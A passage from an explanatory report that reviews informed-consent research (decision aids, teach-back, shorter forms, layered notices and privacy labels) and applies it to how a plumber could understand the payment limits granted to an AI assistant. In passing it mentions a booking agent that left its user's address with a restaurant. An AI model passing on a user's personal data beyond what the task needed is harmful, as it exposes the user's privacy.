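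A values exercise for the plumber could use multicriteria decision analysis. Suppose the aid scores each option from 0 to 10 on three features, and the plumber divides 100 points of weight among them. The table shows the scores with two possible sets of weights:

| Feature | Weights if time matters most | Weights if control matters more | Keep | Approve each | Bounded | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
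| Saving time | 60 | 30 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Limiting losses | 30 | 40 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Deciding whom to pay first | 10 | 30 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

For each option, the model multiplies every score by its weight, adds the results and divides by 100. If time matters most, the bounded mandate has the highest total (7.9), followed by approving each payment (6.9), the full mandate (6.0) and keeping the task (4.0). With the other weights, approving each payment has the highest total (7.7), and keeping the task comes second (7.0).

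The scores are partly guesses, though. The 8 for limiting losses assumes that the plumber reads the prompts. If approval fatigue lowers that score to 4, the overall score for approving each payment drops to 6.1 under the second set of weights, and keeping the task becomes the best option. An aid that showed only the best option would hide how much the result depends on an unmeasured score.

### May an aid favour one option?

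Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues (2013), in *Decision Aids*, argue that steering patients towards a particular choice is sometimes more ethical than presenting the options in a balanced way. Baylor College of Medicine's *'Nudge' can be ethical choice* describes their three cases. In early prostate cancer, monitoring the tumour is a reasonable option for some patients, but many doctors barely mention it, so an aid might give it extra prominence. Screening for colorectal cancer has high benefits and low risks, so an aid might present four ways of screening and omit the option not to be screened. After a blood clot in a deep vein, patients choose between daily injections and pills that restrict their diet. An aid might ask what matters to them and then encourage the treatment that fits.

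Supporters of such nudges hope to respect patients' freedom to choose while also doing what is good for them. *Nudging and Informed Consent* describes this as a possible ideal synthesis of two duties. Supporters can also argue that perfect neutrality is impossible, because some option has to come first on the page.

Critics reply that balance is the reason for having an aid. According to the objection summarised in the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law abstract, nudges work through biases and mental shortcuts and so bypass a person's reasoning. If an aid gets more people screened in that way, their health may benefit, but it is hard to call their decision informed. The current version of IPDAS supports the critics' position, since an aid that left out "no screening" where it was a relevant option would not qualify as a decision aid. Robert Volk, who co-wrote the 2013 paper,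 later co-led that update.

Of the three cases, the prostate case carries over best to delegation. If set-up screens leave out the option of keeping the task, an aid that displays it prominently corrects a bias toward delegating. The colorectal case needs strong evidence that one option is better for nearly everyone, and delegation is far from having it, as the row of unknown error rates shows. Even the full mandate, which looks reckless for the plumber's main account, might be sensible for a separate account holding $200.

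The blood-clot case is the most tempting because the encouragement follows from the person's own values. In the plumber's exercise, however, the plumber supplies only the weights, and whoever builds the aid supplies the scores. A company that earns more when people delegate more has a reason to score a full mandate generously, and if its AI also writes the aid, the company is advising people on its own product. At a minimum, the aid should state who set the scores and who profits from each option, and let the plumber adjust a score to see whether the recommendation changes.

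## Does asking people to explain it back improve their understanding?

A decision aid can show the plumber that $500 is the limit for each payment, but it can't show whether the plumber understood that. Asking "do you understand?" doesn't show much either. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a 2026 study from Romania, found a gap between how well patients thought they understood what they were consenting to and how well they did when tested. In teach-back, the person is asked to explain the information instead.

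Clinicians use the term "teach-back" loosely, so *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) gives a working definition. The doctor explains something new, then says something like "I want to make sure I explained correctly", so that the patient doesn't feel examined, and asks them to explain it back in their own words. The doctor corrects any mistakes, fills in anything missing, explains it differently if necessary, and asks again until the patient's account is right.

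### The plumber explains the mandate

Suppose a technician is setting up the plumber's assistant and explaining the mandate one part at a time. After covering email and bookings, the technician explains that the assistant may pay suppliers up to $500 per payment without asking, with no daily or monthly limit. "I want to check that I explained that properly," the technician says, and asks how much the assistant could pay out tomorrow while the plumber is at work. The plumber answers that it could pay $500 and would have to ask about anything above that.

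The plumber is right that the assistant must ask before making a larger payment, but wrong about the total. The technician explains that the limit applies to each payment separately, so twenty bills of $490 would all go through in one day. The technician then asks again with a different case, in which a supplier's system sends the same $300 invoice ten times. The plumber works out that the assistant could pay all ten, a total of $3,000, and now wants to know how to add a daily limit.

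The mistake came out because the plumber had to use the rule to work out an amount of money. Repeating the terms would not have exposed it, since the plumber could have recited "per payment" perfectly.

Another way to check understanding is a quiz with feedback. People might mark "The assistant can spend more than $500 in a day" true or false, then see a correction if they are wrong. But someone who guesses has an even chance of being right, and a quiz only catches mistakes its writer thought of. Teach-back can also reveal mistakes nobody expected, provided the listener notices them.

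### Three successes out of three

A systematic review of studies published between 2008 and 2018 compared ways to improve patients' understanding when they consent to surgery and other procedures. It covered 52 studies of 60 interventions, and counted how many of these improved understanding significantly more than ordinary consent did:

| Type of intervention | Significant improvement |
|---|---|
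| Conversation with teach-back, or with a test and feedback | 3 of 3 |
| Interactive digital program | 11 of 13 |
| Several components combined | 2 of 3 |
| Video, pictures or audio | 15 of 27 |
| Written material | 6 of 14 |

Teach-back shares the top row with testing and feedback, but that row contains only three trials. If only 37% of such interventions worked, a smaller share than for written material, all three trials would still succeed about 5% of the time.

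The three trials also tested different things. In one, by Bennett and colleagues (2009), patients due for spinal injections had to repeat 12 key points to the doctor without error. They scored 7.4 out of 10 on a test, compared with 5.5 for patients who went through ordinary consent. But patients who looked at diagrams of the same 12 points scored 7.3, so repeating the points had little advantage over seeing them illustrated. Another trial used a quiz and a phone call. Only the third resembles teach-back as Seely and colleagues define it.

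Counting significant results also ignores how large the improvements were, and it favours big trials. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) lists a comparison of 32 people in which questions and corrections raised scores from 57% to 67%. The difference was not significant, so it counts as a failure. The trial closest to teach-back in the table above raised scores by only 3.2 percentage points, but it had 575 patients, so the difference was significant and it counts as a success. Judging from that trial's reported p-value, a trial of 100 patients with the same true effect would reach significance only about one time in seven.

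The reviewers could not calculate an average effect because the studies measured understanding in different ways. Some researchers used true-or-false questions, while others phoned patients and asked them to list the risks they remembered. Some tested people within an hour and others after days or weeks. In 42 of the 52 studies, the researchers used an unvalidated test, and many described ordinary consent too vaguely to show what they were comparing the intervention with. The reviewers rated 23 studies at high risk of bias and none at low risk.

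The evidence is somewhat stronger if we include the digital programs that tested people and gave feedback. All eight interventions, counting these programs and the three conversations, succeeded, compared with 23 of the 43 that weren't interactive. That result is harder to attribute to luck, but it supports quizzes with feedback at least as much as it supports teach-back.

### A small gain and a large one

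The 575-patient trial, *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010), took place in seven American veterans' hospitals, where doctors already used a computer program to obtain consent. For about half of the patients, the researchers had the program also prompt the doctor to ask the patient to recount key information before signing. The doctor could then explain again whatever the patient had missed.

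On a test immediately afterwards, these patients scored 71.4%, compared with 68.2% for the others, and their consent process took 2.6 minutes longer. The gain was largest among patients having surgery on the carotid artery in the neck, where the two groups scored 73.4% and 67.7%.

The tests had 23 to 26 questions, so the average gain was less than one more right answer. Correcting even one mistake can matter a great deal if it is one like the plumber's. But the average doesn't show whether doctors corrected one mistake in most patients or several in a few, or whether any of these mistakes would have affected the patient's decision.

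The patients who repeated the information still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. Yet they could not sign until they had stated the key elements satisfactorily, according to *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent* (Prochazka, Fink and colleagues, 2014). Doctors may have accepted vague answers, or the test may have covered things outside the key elements. Either way, passing the check did not guarantee that a patient understood the rest of the information.

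*The Knowledge Test Feedback Intervention (KTFI) increases knowledge level of spinal stenosis patients before operation* (Kesänen, Leino-Kilpi and colleagues, 2016) reports a much larger gain. The study included 100 patients in Finland who were about to have surgery for a narrowed spinal canal. All of them took a test in which they marked 27 statements "true", "false" or "do not know". Half then received a corrected copy by post and a call from a nurse, who spent an average of 21 minutes confirming their right answers and discussing the wrong ones. The other half received a call about their medical history.

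Both groups received the hospital's usual preparation for surgery. Their average scores out of 27 were:

| Time of test | Feedback and tailored call | Usual preparation |
|---|---|---|
| After deciding on surgery | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| On admission to hospital | 21.6 | 13.9 |
| On discharge | 21.4 | 15.4 |
| Three months after surgery | 21.2 | 15.2 |
| Six months after surgery | 20.3 | 14.6 |

On admission, the difference was 7.7 right answers, or about 29 percentage points, which is about nine times the gain in the veterans' hospitals. Time may explain part of the contrast, since the nurse's call was about eight times as long as the extra conversation with the doctor. The Finnish patients also had more to learn, since they initially got only half the answers right, while the veterans scored 68% without the added step.

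### Teaching to the test

The gain was also large because the Finnish patients had seen the questions before. The same 27 statements made up the first test, the corrected copy, the agenda for the nurse's call and every later test. A patient who first marked "Smoking enhances the healing of the operation wound" as true only had to remember later that the right answer was "false".

Kesänen and colleagues acknowledge that patients may have remembered answers without understanding the subject. They also suggest that the varying interval between tests may not have affected the result, because scores stayed stable for six months. But patients had the corrected copy and took the three-month and six-month tests at home, so some could have looked up the answers. That makes these scores weak evidence that the knowledge lasted. The results on admission and discharge are more convincing because patients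 took those tests in hospital.

The scoring could also have inflated the gain. "Do not know" counted as wrong, so patients who became more willing to guess would have scored higher without learning anything. Someone who replaced ten answers of "do not know" with random guesses would gain five points on average.

In *Spinal stenosis patients’ visual and verbal description of the comprehension of their surgery*, Kesänen and colleagues gave the same patients a task closer to teach-back, asking them to describe their operation in their own words and draw the incision on an outline of the body. On admission, 48% of those who had received the feedback described their operation correctly, compared with 61% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. At six months the figure was 64% in both groups. The drawings did not differ significantly between the groups at any point either.

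The results don't show whether patients understood what the nurse had corrected or only memorised 27 answers. Kesänen and colleagues note that the feedback did not cover the surgical procedure itself, so the patients were describing something the nurse had not set out to teach. The researchers had expected better general knowledge to help patients understand the procedure, but it didn't.

For this reason, nobody can say how much of the 7.7-point gain came from testing people on the items they had been taught. A trial could find out by giving patients feedback on half the statements, then testing them on all the statements in both the original and new wording. If patients improved only on the statements they had discussed, and only in the original wording, memory would probably explain the gain.

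Teaching to the test is less of a problem for the terms of a mandate. If the plumber learns that there is no daily limit and can say so, the plumber knows it, even if the technician taught exactly that point. Teaching to the test is a much bigger problem when a few questions are meant to measure wider understanding. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (2025), people got about 90% of the factual questions right, but only about 35% correctly answered the one question that required an inference. That question may just have been hard, but the gap is a reason for the technician to follow the question about the $490 bills with one about the duplicated invoice, so that the plumber can't pass by repeating the correction.

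### Is it the explaining that helps?

Teach-back combines several things that might improve understanding: more time, a second explanation, correction of specific mistakes, and the effort of putting the information into one's own words. Most trials compare all of these together with ordinary consent, so they can't separate the effects.

Nishimura and colleagues reviewed 54 interventions for people deciding whether to take part in medical research. Only one of the three that used tests and feedback significantly improved understanding. In that experiment (Taub and colleagues, 1983), older volunteers who got anything wrong could take the same quiz up to three times. They scored 89%, compared with 69% in the control group, but the objection about teaching to the test applies here too.

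The other two came from a study by Eyler and colleagues (2004) of people with mental illness, and they offer a rare hint about why such questions might help. Staff asked questions while going through the consent information. In one version they gave the correct answer immediately after asking, and in the other they waited for the participant to answer first. The average scores were 68% and 67%, against 57% without the questions. If the effort of answering mattered most, people who had to answer should have done better. However, the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real advantage.

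Nishimura and colleagues also describe a more basic flaw in studies of quizzes, which is that often only the people who fail the first test take a second or third one. Their scores tend to rise partly because they have practised and partly because some were unlucky the first time. Without a group that retakes the test without feedback, researchers can't tell how much the feedback contributed.

Longer conversations did somewhat better, with significant gains in three of six trials. Nishimura and colleagues pooled four of these studies and found a significant improvement, although they report it as 0.53 standard deviations in the abstract and 1.03 in the main text. In one of the six trials, cancer patients who received an extra phone call from a nurse scored 83%, compared with 66% for those who didn't. So a good conversation may account for much of the benefit, even when nobody formally asks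 the patient to explain it back.

More recent research hasn't settled this. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, found moderate-certainty evidence that programs including teach-back help people give children the right dose of medicine. But it concluded that teach-back's own contribution remains uncertain because researchers so often combined it with other methods. In a 2026 trial, *Implementation of Teach-Back method based on KWL strategy*, medical caregivers learned more than they would have from lectures, but their course also combined teach-back with another learning strategy and new teaching materials.

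Even if explaining something aloud doesn't improve memory, it shows the listener what to correct. Without the plumber's wrong answer, the technician might have spent the extra two minutes on how the calendar works.

### Teach-back in ordinary use

Studies of teach-back outside consent are mostly favourable. *Teach-back* (2020), a review of 20 studies of its use in health care, found it effective in 19. But the benefits ranged from remembering information to fewer returns to hospital, and the reviewers rated seven of the studies as weak.

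*The impact of nursing intervention based on teach-back method on self-management behavior* (2026) studied 210 patients after aortic surgery and found that 55% of those taught with teach-back fully mastered the material, compared with 40% under routine nursing. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (2026) describes studies in which heart patients' gains in knowledge lasted at least three months. These patients were learning to look after themselves, so they had good reason to keep using what they learned. A principal who sets up an AI assistant and then ignores it may forget the terms sooner.

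Patients in the veterans' hospitals did not seem to find the questions tiresome or humiliating. Prochazka and colleagues report that 90% of patients who repeated the information strongly agreed that they were satisfied with the consent process, compared with 87% of the others. More of them also felt that they had received the right amount of information about alternatives to surgery (80% against 69%). But this was the only clear difference among seven comparisons, and it would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

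The repeat-back patients also did not find the consent information noticeably easier to understand, although they scored slightly higher on the test. Asking them only how easy it was to understand would have missed this improvement.

Seely, Higgs and colleagues (2022), in *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, measured trust as well as understanding. They had 34 volunteers play patients about to have their gallbladder removed, with medical students acting as surgeons. Everyone heard the same explanation, but half of the volunteers then explained the risks, benefits and alternatives back, heard corrections, and explained them again. These volunteers scored 8.35 out of 10 on a quiz, compared with 7.38 for the others. They also trusted the surgeon more, with a score of 3.92 on a four-point scale compared with 3.51. Their visits took about two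 and a half minutes longer.

The experiment was small, and none of the participants was facing a real operation. If the effect on trust is real, it is good when the surgeon deserves that trust, but it could also make a plumber more comfortable with an AI assistant that doesn't.

Teach-back would take only a couple of minutes of the plumber's time during set-up, but professionals don't necessarily use it even when it's quick. Seely and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which trainee doctors believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but did so 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time. A company that told its technicians to use teach-back would need to observe some of the conversations, because the technicians' own reports could be badly wrong.

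## Do shorter and plainer consent forms help?

Teach-back takes up a listener's time with every person, but a form only has to be made clearer once, and there is plenty of room for improvement. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) note in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* that the forms for large COVID-19 vaccine trials averaged over 8,000 words. A typical form requires an 11th-grade reading level (age 16 or 17), while 54% of American adults read below a sixth-grade level (age 11 or 12).

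People who ask for simpler forms may want fewer words, easier words, a better layout, or all of these. One change doesn't guarantee the others: a lawyer can write a short sentence that few people can follow, and a long form can consist of words that every child knows. Researchers often measure difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (average words per sentence) + 11.8 × (average syllables per word) − 15.59

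The formula does not measure meaning, so "There is no daily limit" and "There is a daily limit" both score at about a third-grade level.

### The medium-length form did best

Emanuel and colleagues started with a 21-page consent form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a real trial of a drug to prevent strokes. They wrote a 14-page version with everyday words, shorter sentences, tables of risks and a timeline of clinic visits, and a three-page version adapted from a US Food and Drug Administration summary template. 334 adults from a national survey panel each read one version online and imagined deciding whether to join the trial. They then answered 14 questions without being able to look back at the form.

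| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Reading grade | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Knew the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Felt well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |
| Likely to join the trial | 29.1% | 18.7% | 18.6% |

Readers of the medium form scored significantly higher than readers of the long or short form, whose scores did not differ significantly from each other. The medium form had fewer words, easier words and a better layout than the long one, so the trial can't show which change produced the 13.6-point gain.

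The medium and short forms both used easy words, tables and timelines, so they differed mainly in how much they told the reader. Cutting another 2,565 words lowered the average score by 10 points, or 1.4 questions. Some of that drop may come from questions about facts that the short form left out or barely covered. Readers of the short form were also the most likely to want more information about the study's procedures.

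Almost everyone felt well informed, including the readers of the long form, who got a third of the questions wrong.

### Cutting words without making them easier

In a real trial, people also talk to staff, and Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that these conversations might eliminate the differences between forms. That may have happened in a much larger study that Emanuel also worked on. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) included 4,229 people who had agreed to join a trial of HIV treatment, at 154 sites in 21 countries. The concise form had 1,821 words, almost 70% fewer than the standard form's 5,927.

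Comprehension hardly differed between the groups, which both had a median score of 13 out of 16. On the question of how researchers would assign people to treatments, 80.2% of those with the concise form answered correctly, compared with 82.0% of the other group. After adjustment for differences between sites, the gap was less than one point (95% confidence interval from 3.7 points worse to 5.2 points better with the concise form). The concise form is therefore unlikely to have brought a large benefit or done serious harm.

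But the concise form was only slightly easier to read, at a grade 9.2 reading level instead of 10.3. Grady and colleagues had trouble simplifying it because sponsors and review committees worried about the rules and about giving people less information. Their result is good evidence about the effect of cutting words, but much weaker evidence about the effect of using easier ones.

Researchers at a mother-and-child hospital in Montreal gave parents of hospitalised children either a standard or a simplified consent form for a fictitious diabetes trial. In English, the simplified version had 4,459 words instead of 8,110, with more bullet points and diagrams. But 1,421 of those words were Quebec's standard legal clauses, which the researchers could not change, and both versions were at an 11th- to 12th-grade reading level. Among the 135 parents who read the whole form, the average scores were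 almost identical, at 17.87 and 17.75 out of 25.

The Montreal researchers cut 45% of the words, almost the same share as Emanuel and colleagues cut for their medium form, and both teams added visual aids. The clearest difference is that only Emanuel and colleagues made the language much easier. This suggests that easier language produced much of the benefit, although the Montreal parents were also unusually well educated, had a day to read the form, and took a different test.

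In a 2016 study, Krishnamurti and Argo let 118 people with asthma decide what to cut from a consent form. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Krishnamurti works, the new forms were 86% shorter and people understood them equally well. The 86% refers to sentences, since most of the patients wanted to keep only 44 of the original 322. Another 83 people then tested three versions, including a video. Each version had only about 28 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

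*Comprehension and Informed Consent* (Stunkel, Benson and colleagues, 2010) also found about the same comprehension with concise and standard forms among 138 volunteers. These studies give little reason to expect that shortening a form will by itself improve understanding, but they do suggest that much of the text in long forms adds nothing to it.

### Easier words and better layout

The evidence for easier words is mixed too. In an experiment by Paris and colleagues (2010) with 115 patients, listed by Nishimura and colleagues, systematic improvements to readability raised scores only from 67% to 69%. Coyne, Xu and colleagues (2003) interviewed 207 cancer patients for *Randomized, controlled trial of an easy-to-read informed consent statement*. Those with the easier form were less anxious and more satisfied, but Grady and colleagues count the study among those that found no significant gain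 in understanding.

Larger reductions in reading level have helped more. *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials* describes a study by Young and colleagues in which people understood a sixth-grade form significantly better than one at a 16th-grade level, roughly the level of a university graduate. It also describes a study by Dresden and Levitt in which people retained more from a form at grade 8.7 than from one at grade 12, though the grade 8.7 form was also shorter. Perhaps a drop of one grade, as in the HIV trial, is too small to notice.

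A team led by Alan Tait asked 640 parents of children awaiting surgery to consider a trial of a fictional painkiller, according to *Research uncovers formula for enhancing informed consent* (2013), a news report on the study. The researchers varied the form's length, reading level, type size and graphics, and whether parents also heard an explanation. Different parents received different combinations, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each change separately.

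According to the report, graphics raised the odds of understanding by 50%, and larger type with wider margins raised them by 35%. Writing at a 12th-grade level instead of an eighth-grade level lowered the odds by 75%, and adding a few pages made understanding 71% less likely. If the 75% figure is correct and half of the parents understood the easier form, only a fifth would understand the harder one. But a journalist can easily mistake an odds ratio of 0.75, which is a 25% drop, for a 75% drop, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

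Tait advised combining the changes, since one alone often fails. Parents who had all five helpful features scored 75% better than those who had only one.

Yu, Fischhoff and Krishnamurti (2019), in *Implementing a New Common Rule Requirement for Informed Consent*, came closer to testing layout alone. They gave 495 people with asthma one of five versions of a form. One was the original, with about 6,000 words, and another was cut to about 2,000. The other three used the shorter text, but one put the most relevant sections first, one presented the text as web pages that people could open in any order, and one added a box at the top with the ten statements that other patients had rated most relevant.

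On the nine true-or-false items that mattered most to the decision, readers of the original scored 59% and readers of the version with the box scored 65%. Readers of the other versions scored about 62%, which was not significantly better than the original. These scores are low, because guessing every item would give 50% on average. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't know, they knew 17% of the items after reading the original and 30% after reading the version with the box. The box also repeated facts that appeared further down, so its readers may have done better just because they read those facts twice.

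### Are people more willing to sign a short form?

*Randomized, Double-Blind Trial on the Impact of Word Count* (2021) gave people with a history of cancer either a 2,000-word or a 6,000-word mock consent form for the same trial. Among the 240 people compared, 84% of those given the short form signed or said they would be willing to, versus 73% of those given the long one (P = .04).

The gap in willingness to sign, a secondary outcome, could be chance. On the main outcome, 91% of people who read the long form agreed that the information had helped them decide, compared with 84% for the short form, but the difference was not significant. In Emanuel and colleagues' trial, people were more willing to join after reading the long form, though that difference could be chance too. But *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, by Matsui, Lie and colleagues (2012),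 found that the short form also compared well on consent rates, recall and trust in a real genetic study.

If the gap is real, the long form may have put people off because it was tedious. The median reading time was 8 minutes for the short form and 12 for the long one. At 238 words per minute, the average speed that Emanuel and colleagues use, 2,000 words take a little over 8 minutes and 6,000 take 25. So at least half of the people given the long form must have skipped parts or read at more than twice that speed. If some refused because they were tired of reading, a shorter form would have removed a bad reason for saying no.

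The other possibility is that more people signed because they had read less that worried them. With 4,000 fewer words, the form may have said less about risks and burdens that were good reasons to refuse.

The signatures alone can't show which explanation is right. The same is true of the results for rural patients summarised in Mayo Clinic's *Consent Forms In Cancer Research*, where 41 of 47 signed the short form and 30 of 42 signed the long one. Researchers would have to test what people understood, including whether the additional signers knew the main risks.

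Likewise, if a shorter description of a mandate brought an AI company 11 more customers per hundred, the company should check whether those customers knew what they had authorised before calling the new text clearer.

### What to cut from a mandate, and what to add

Medical researchers started with forms of several thousand words. The permission that misled the plumber was a single line, so there was almost nothing to cut. Here are three ways to write it:

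- **Legal wording (21 words):** "The user hereby authorises the assistant to initiate disbursements to suppliers, without prior confirmation, in amounts not exceeding $500 per transaction."
- **Shorter and easier (13 words):** "The assistant can pay suppliers up to $500 per payment without asking you."
- **Easy but longer (50 words):** "The assistant can pay suppliers without asking you. Each payment can be up to $500. There is no daily limit. It could make twenty payments of $490 in one day, which is $9,800. You can add a daily limit, choose to approve each payment, or keep doing the job yourself."

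The 13-word version is better written, but the plumber would probably make the same mistake with it. The 50-word version addresses the mistake directly. It also fits the advice of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in *Writing an Effective Consent Form Resource and Tools* (2026), to put one idea in each sentence and keep sentences to an average of 15 words or fewer. None of these trials tested such a text, but most of its extra words state a missing limit, a consequence and the alternatives. An editor could easily cut all three to shorten the screen.

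The fact that a limit is missing is especially easy to leave out, because a list of what the assistant may do can be complete without it. Alternatives can be left out even when readers choose what to keep. The asthma patients in Krishnamurti and Argo's study left out the sentences about other available treatments because these would not have affected their decision to enrol. If a company let its users edit the plumber's screen, they might also remove the option of keeping the task themselves.

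The asthma patients also cut 63 sentences about data protection down to two. That may be sensible in a medical trial, where such passages mostly reassure people. But passing on data can be part of an AI agent's task, as when the booking agent left its user's address with a restaurant that had no table. The mandate should specify who may receive the plumber's customer records, even if most users would skip that line.

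A mandate that covers email, bookings and payments may still grow long. It is then better to cut repetition and legal boilerplate than limits or consequences, and a company could move its liability terms to a separate document if they don't change what the assistant may do. But brevity doesn't guarantee attention. IRB Advisor's *Is ‘Informed Consent’ an Oxymoron?* reports on research in which participants liked a brief consent process, yet 14% did not know their answers would be anonymous.

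People may also need more time with the text. In the HIV trial, 86% of participants at sites that always mailed the form before the visit understood how researchers would assign treatments, compared with 78% at other sites. The sites chose for themselves whether to mail it, so those that always did may have been better organised. Still, sending the plumber the terms the evening before the technician comes would take almost no effort.

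## Could layered notices and label-style summaries disclose what an AI is allowed to do?

Sending the terms early helps only a plumber who reads them, and very few people read software terms. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) describes a study of more than 90,000 American households in which only one or two of every thousand software shoppers opened the licence agreement. Designers of layered notices and privacy labels accept that most people won't read everything, so they put a few facts where someone in a hurry might see them.

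### How layers and labels work

In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues describe the version of the layered notice that the law firm Hunton & Williams popularised. Its one-screen summary on top uses standard headings, but each company writes its own text under them.

European data protection authorities issued guidance on writing layered notices in the mid-2000s. Britain's Information Commissioner also called for them, citing research in which nearly 75% of people said they would read privacy policies if these were better designed. Layering can also help companies comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018 and requires them to tell people a long list of facts about their data while being concise. A company can do both by putting the essentials on top and the rest one click away.

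A privacy "nutrition label" is a grid. Each row is a type of data, such as location, and each column is a use, such as marketing. Privacy Patterns' *Privacy Labels* describes a design in which a dark red square means that the company will use the data that way and a light blue square means that it won't. Two other colours mark uses that people can opt out of or into. Every company's label has the same layout, so people who learn to read one can read the others.

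### Looking up a fact

In 2008, McDonald and colleagues gave 749 internet users one version of one company's privacy policy, with the company's name changed to "Acme", and asked them questions about it. Some people had the ordinary policy and some had a layered notice. Others had a Privacy Finder report, which lists a company's practices in standard sentences. Only three of the six companies had a layered version. The table averages the share of right answers over those three:

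| Question | Ordinary policy | Standard report | Layered notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the site use cookies? | 95% | 94% | 79% |
| May the company share your email address for marketing? | 55% | 65% | 57% |
| May it use your phone number for telemarketing? | 35% | 67% | 28% |

People could answer "yes", "no" or "the policy does not say", so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Readers of the layered notices did slightly worse than that on the telemarketing question. They spent an average of 5.7 minutes on it, compared with 8.2 minutes for readers of ordinary policies.

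Layered notices worked when the top layer contained the answer. One company's top layer explained how to stop marketing email, and 92% of its readers correctly said the company provided a link for this. Another company's top layer had only a link with the words "Web form", which people had to click to learn its purpose, and 18% answered correctly. McDonald and colleagues did not count clicks, but they inferred from such errors that few people went beyond the first page. In their earlier tests of Privacy Finder, people had rarely expanded the report for details. They conclude that a layered notice "effectively hides information" unless its first page covers every topic users care about.

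The people in this experiment had a question to answer and knew the policy might contain the answer. If they seldom opened the lower layer, a plumber with no question in mind has even less reason to open it. The layered notices also seemed clearer than they were. Their readers rated them 4.8 on a seven-point scale for ease of understanding, while readers of the other formats rated theirs 4.4.

Labels have done better in such tests. In an experiment that Patrick Kelley and colleagues published in 2010, 188 of the 764 participants saw a privacy label, 162 a full policy and 78 a layered notice. The rest saw shorter versions of the label, as a table or as text. According to Privacy Patterns, the full label did best, followed by the short versions, and the layered notice did no better than the full policy.

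Apple began requiring privacy labels for new iPhone apps in 2020, and Google followed with labels for Android. Zhang, Klucinec and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Expandable-Grid Designs to Make iOS App Privacy Labels More Usable*, point out that both companies layer their labels, with a compact version that contains very little information and a full one that takes a lot of scrolling on a phone. They rearranged Apple's label as a coloured grid and tested it with 200 iPhone users, who answered questions faster and more accurately with the grid than with the existing label. An early draft put the less common types of data behind a "see more" button, but this confused people in the pilot, so the team showed every row.

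A better layout doesn't help if the label is wrong or people don't look at it. Zhang and colleagues cite studies showing that existing labels are often inaccurate, that few people know about or use them, and that they may answer only about half of people's typical privacy questions.

### Noticing a fact nobody asked about

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested a situation closer to ordinary life. They showed people a privacy notice with an online survey about risky sexual behaviour. The notice had six versions with the same content, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. One version followed every recommended practice, such as clear titles, concrete examples and a readable font, and another followed none. A control group saw a blank screen.

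The clearest notice stated that the researchers would sell people's answers and give them to insurance companies. Yet the recommended practices had little or no effect on what people understood, what rights they expected to have, or how willing they were to share information. People were satisfied with the policy whether they had seen it or a blank screen.

Ben-Shahar had already published a book arguing that such notices are useless, so a reader might suspect bias. To guard against this, he and Chilton circulated a draft of the paper, with the design and their predictions, before they collected any data.

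Ben-Shahar and Chilton's result is compatible with the label's successes because the experiments measure different abilities. Kelley's and Zhang's teams asked people to find a fact, so they knew what to look for. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents had come to fill in a survey and had to get past the notice first. A person can be good at looking up whether a company sells data and still never think to check.

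Connecting an assistant is much more like filling in the survey. The plumber wants the invoices paid, and nobody asks for the largest total that could leave the account in a day. The plumber has already concluded that it is $500, and so wouldn't think to look it up.

An experiment with money at stake fits this explanation. In Bucher, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Economic Curves*, people decided whether to accept or reject privacy policies, and the researchers knew which decision was right. If half of the policies are good, the share of right decisions is:

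accuracy = ½ × (share of good policies accepted) + ½ × (share of bad policies rejected)

Bucher and colleagues varied the stakes and measured how accuracy changed. Short, focused notices substantially improved decisions. Irrelevant details mostly made people reject good policies, while wordy language made them accept more bad ones. The type of error matters for delegation. Suppose people accept 90% of good mandates and reject 70% of bad ones with one notice, but accept 70% of good mandates and reject 90% of bad ones with another. If good and bad mandates are equally common, accuracy is 80% with both notices, but people accept 30% of bad mandates with the first and only 10% with the second.

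Slides by Spurlino, one of the paper's co-authors, describe what appears to be the same experiment, in which people knew in advance which five "red flags" they were supposed to care about. Simplifying a notice helps people who are searching it for something, but Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents had no list of things to look for.

Labels can also affect people who have no list, if someone shows them the label. In an online study from January 2023, which Aviv of George Washington University co-wrote, 1,505 people looked at Apple's labels and rated the apps. Many of the entries made an app seem riskier and people less willing to install it. But this was a survey in which people were asked to consider the label, while shoppers in an app store can scroll past it.

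Even people who read a notice closely may not be guided by its wording. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 social media and email users excerpts from privacy policies about facial recognition at Facebook and email analysis at Google. Some excerpts were explicit, while others came from older versions that had been judged too vague to inform anyone. The University of Chicago Law School reports that people seemed to read the excerpts closely, but the wording made no measurable difference. Whichever version they saw, many believed they had agreed to practices they found highly intrusive. Strahilevitz's explanation is that lawyers focus on the language, while other people also draw on what they already believe companies do. A plumber might likewise interpret a label based on an existing belief that "these assistants can do anything once they're connected" or that "the bank would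 stop it".

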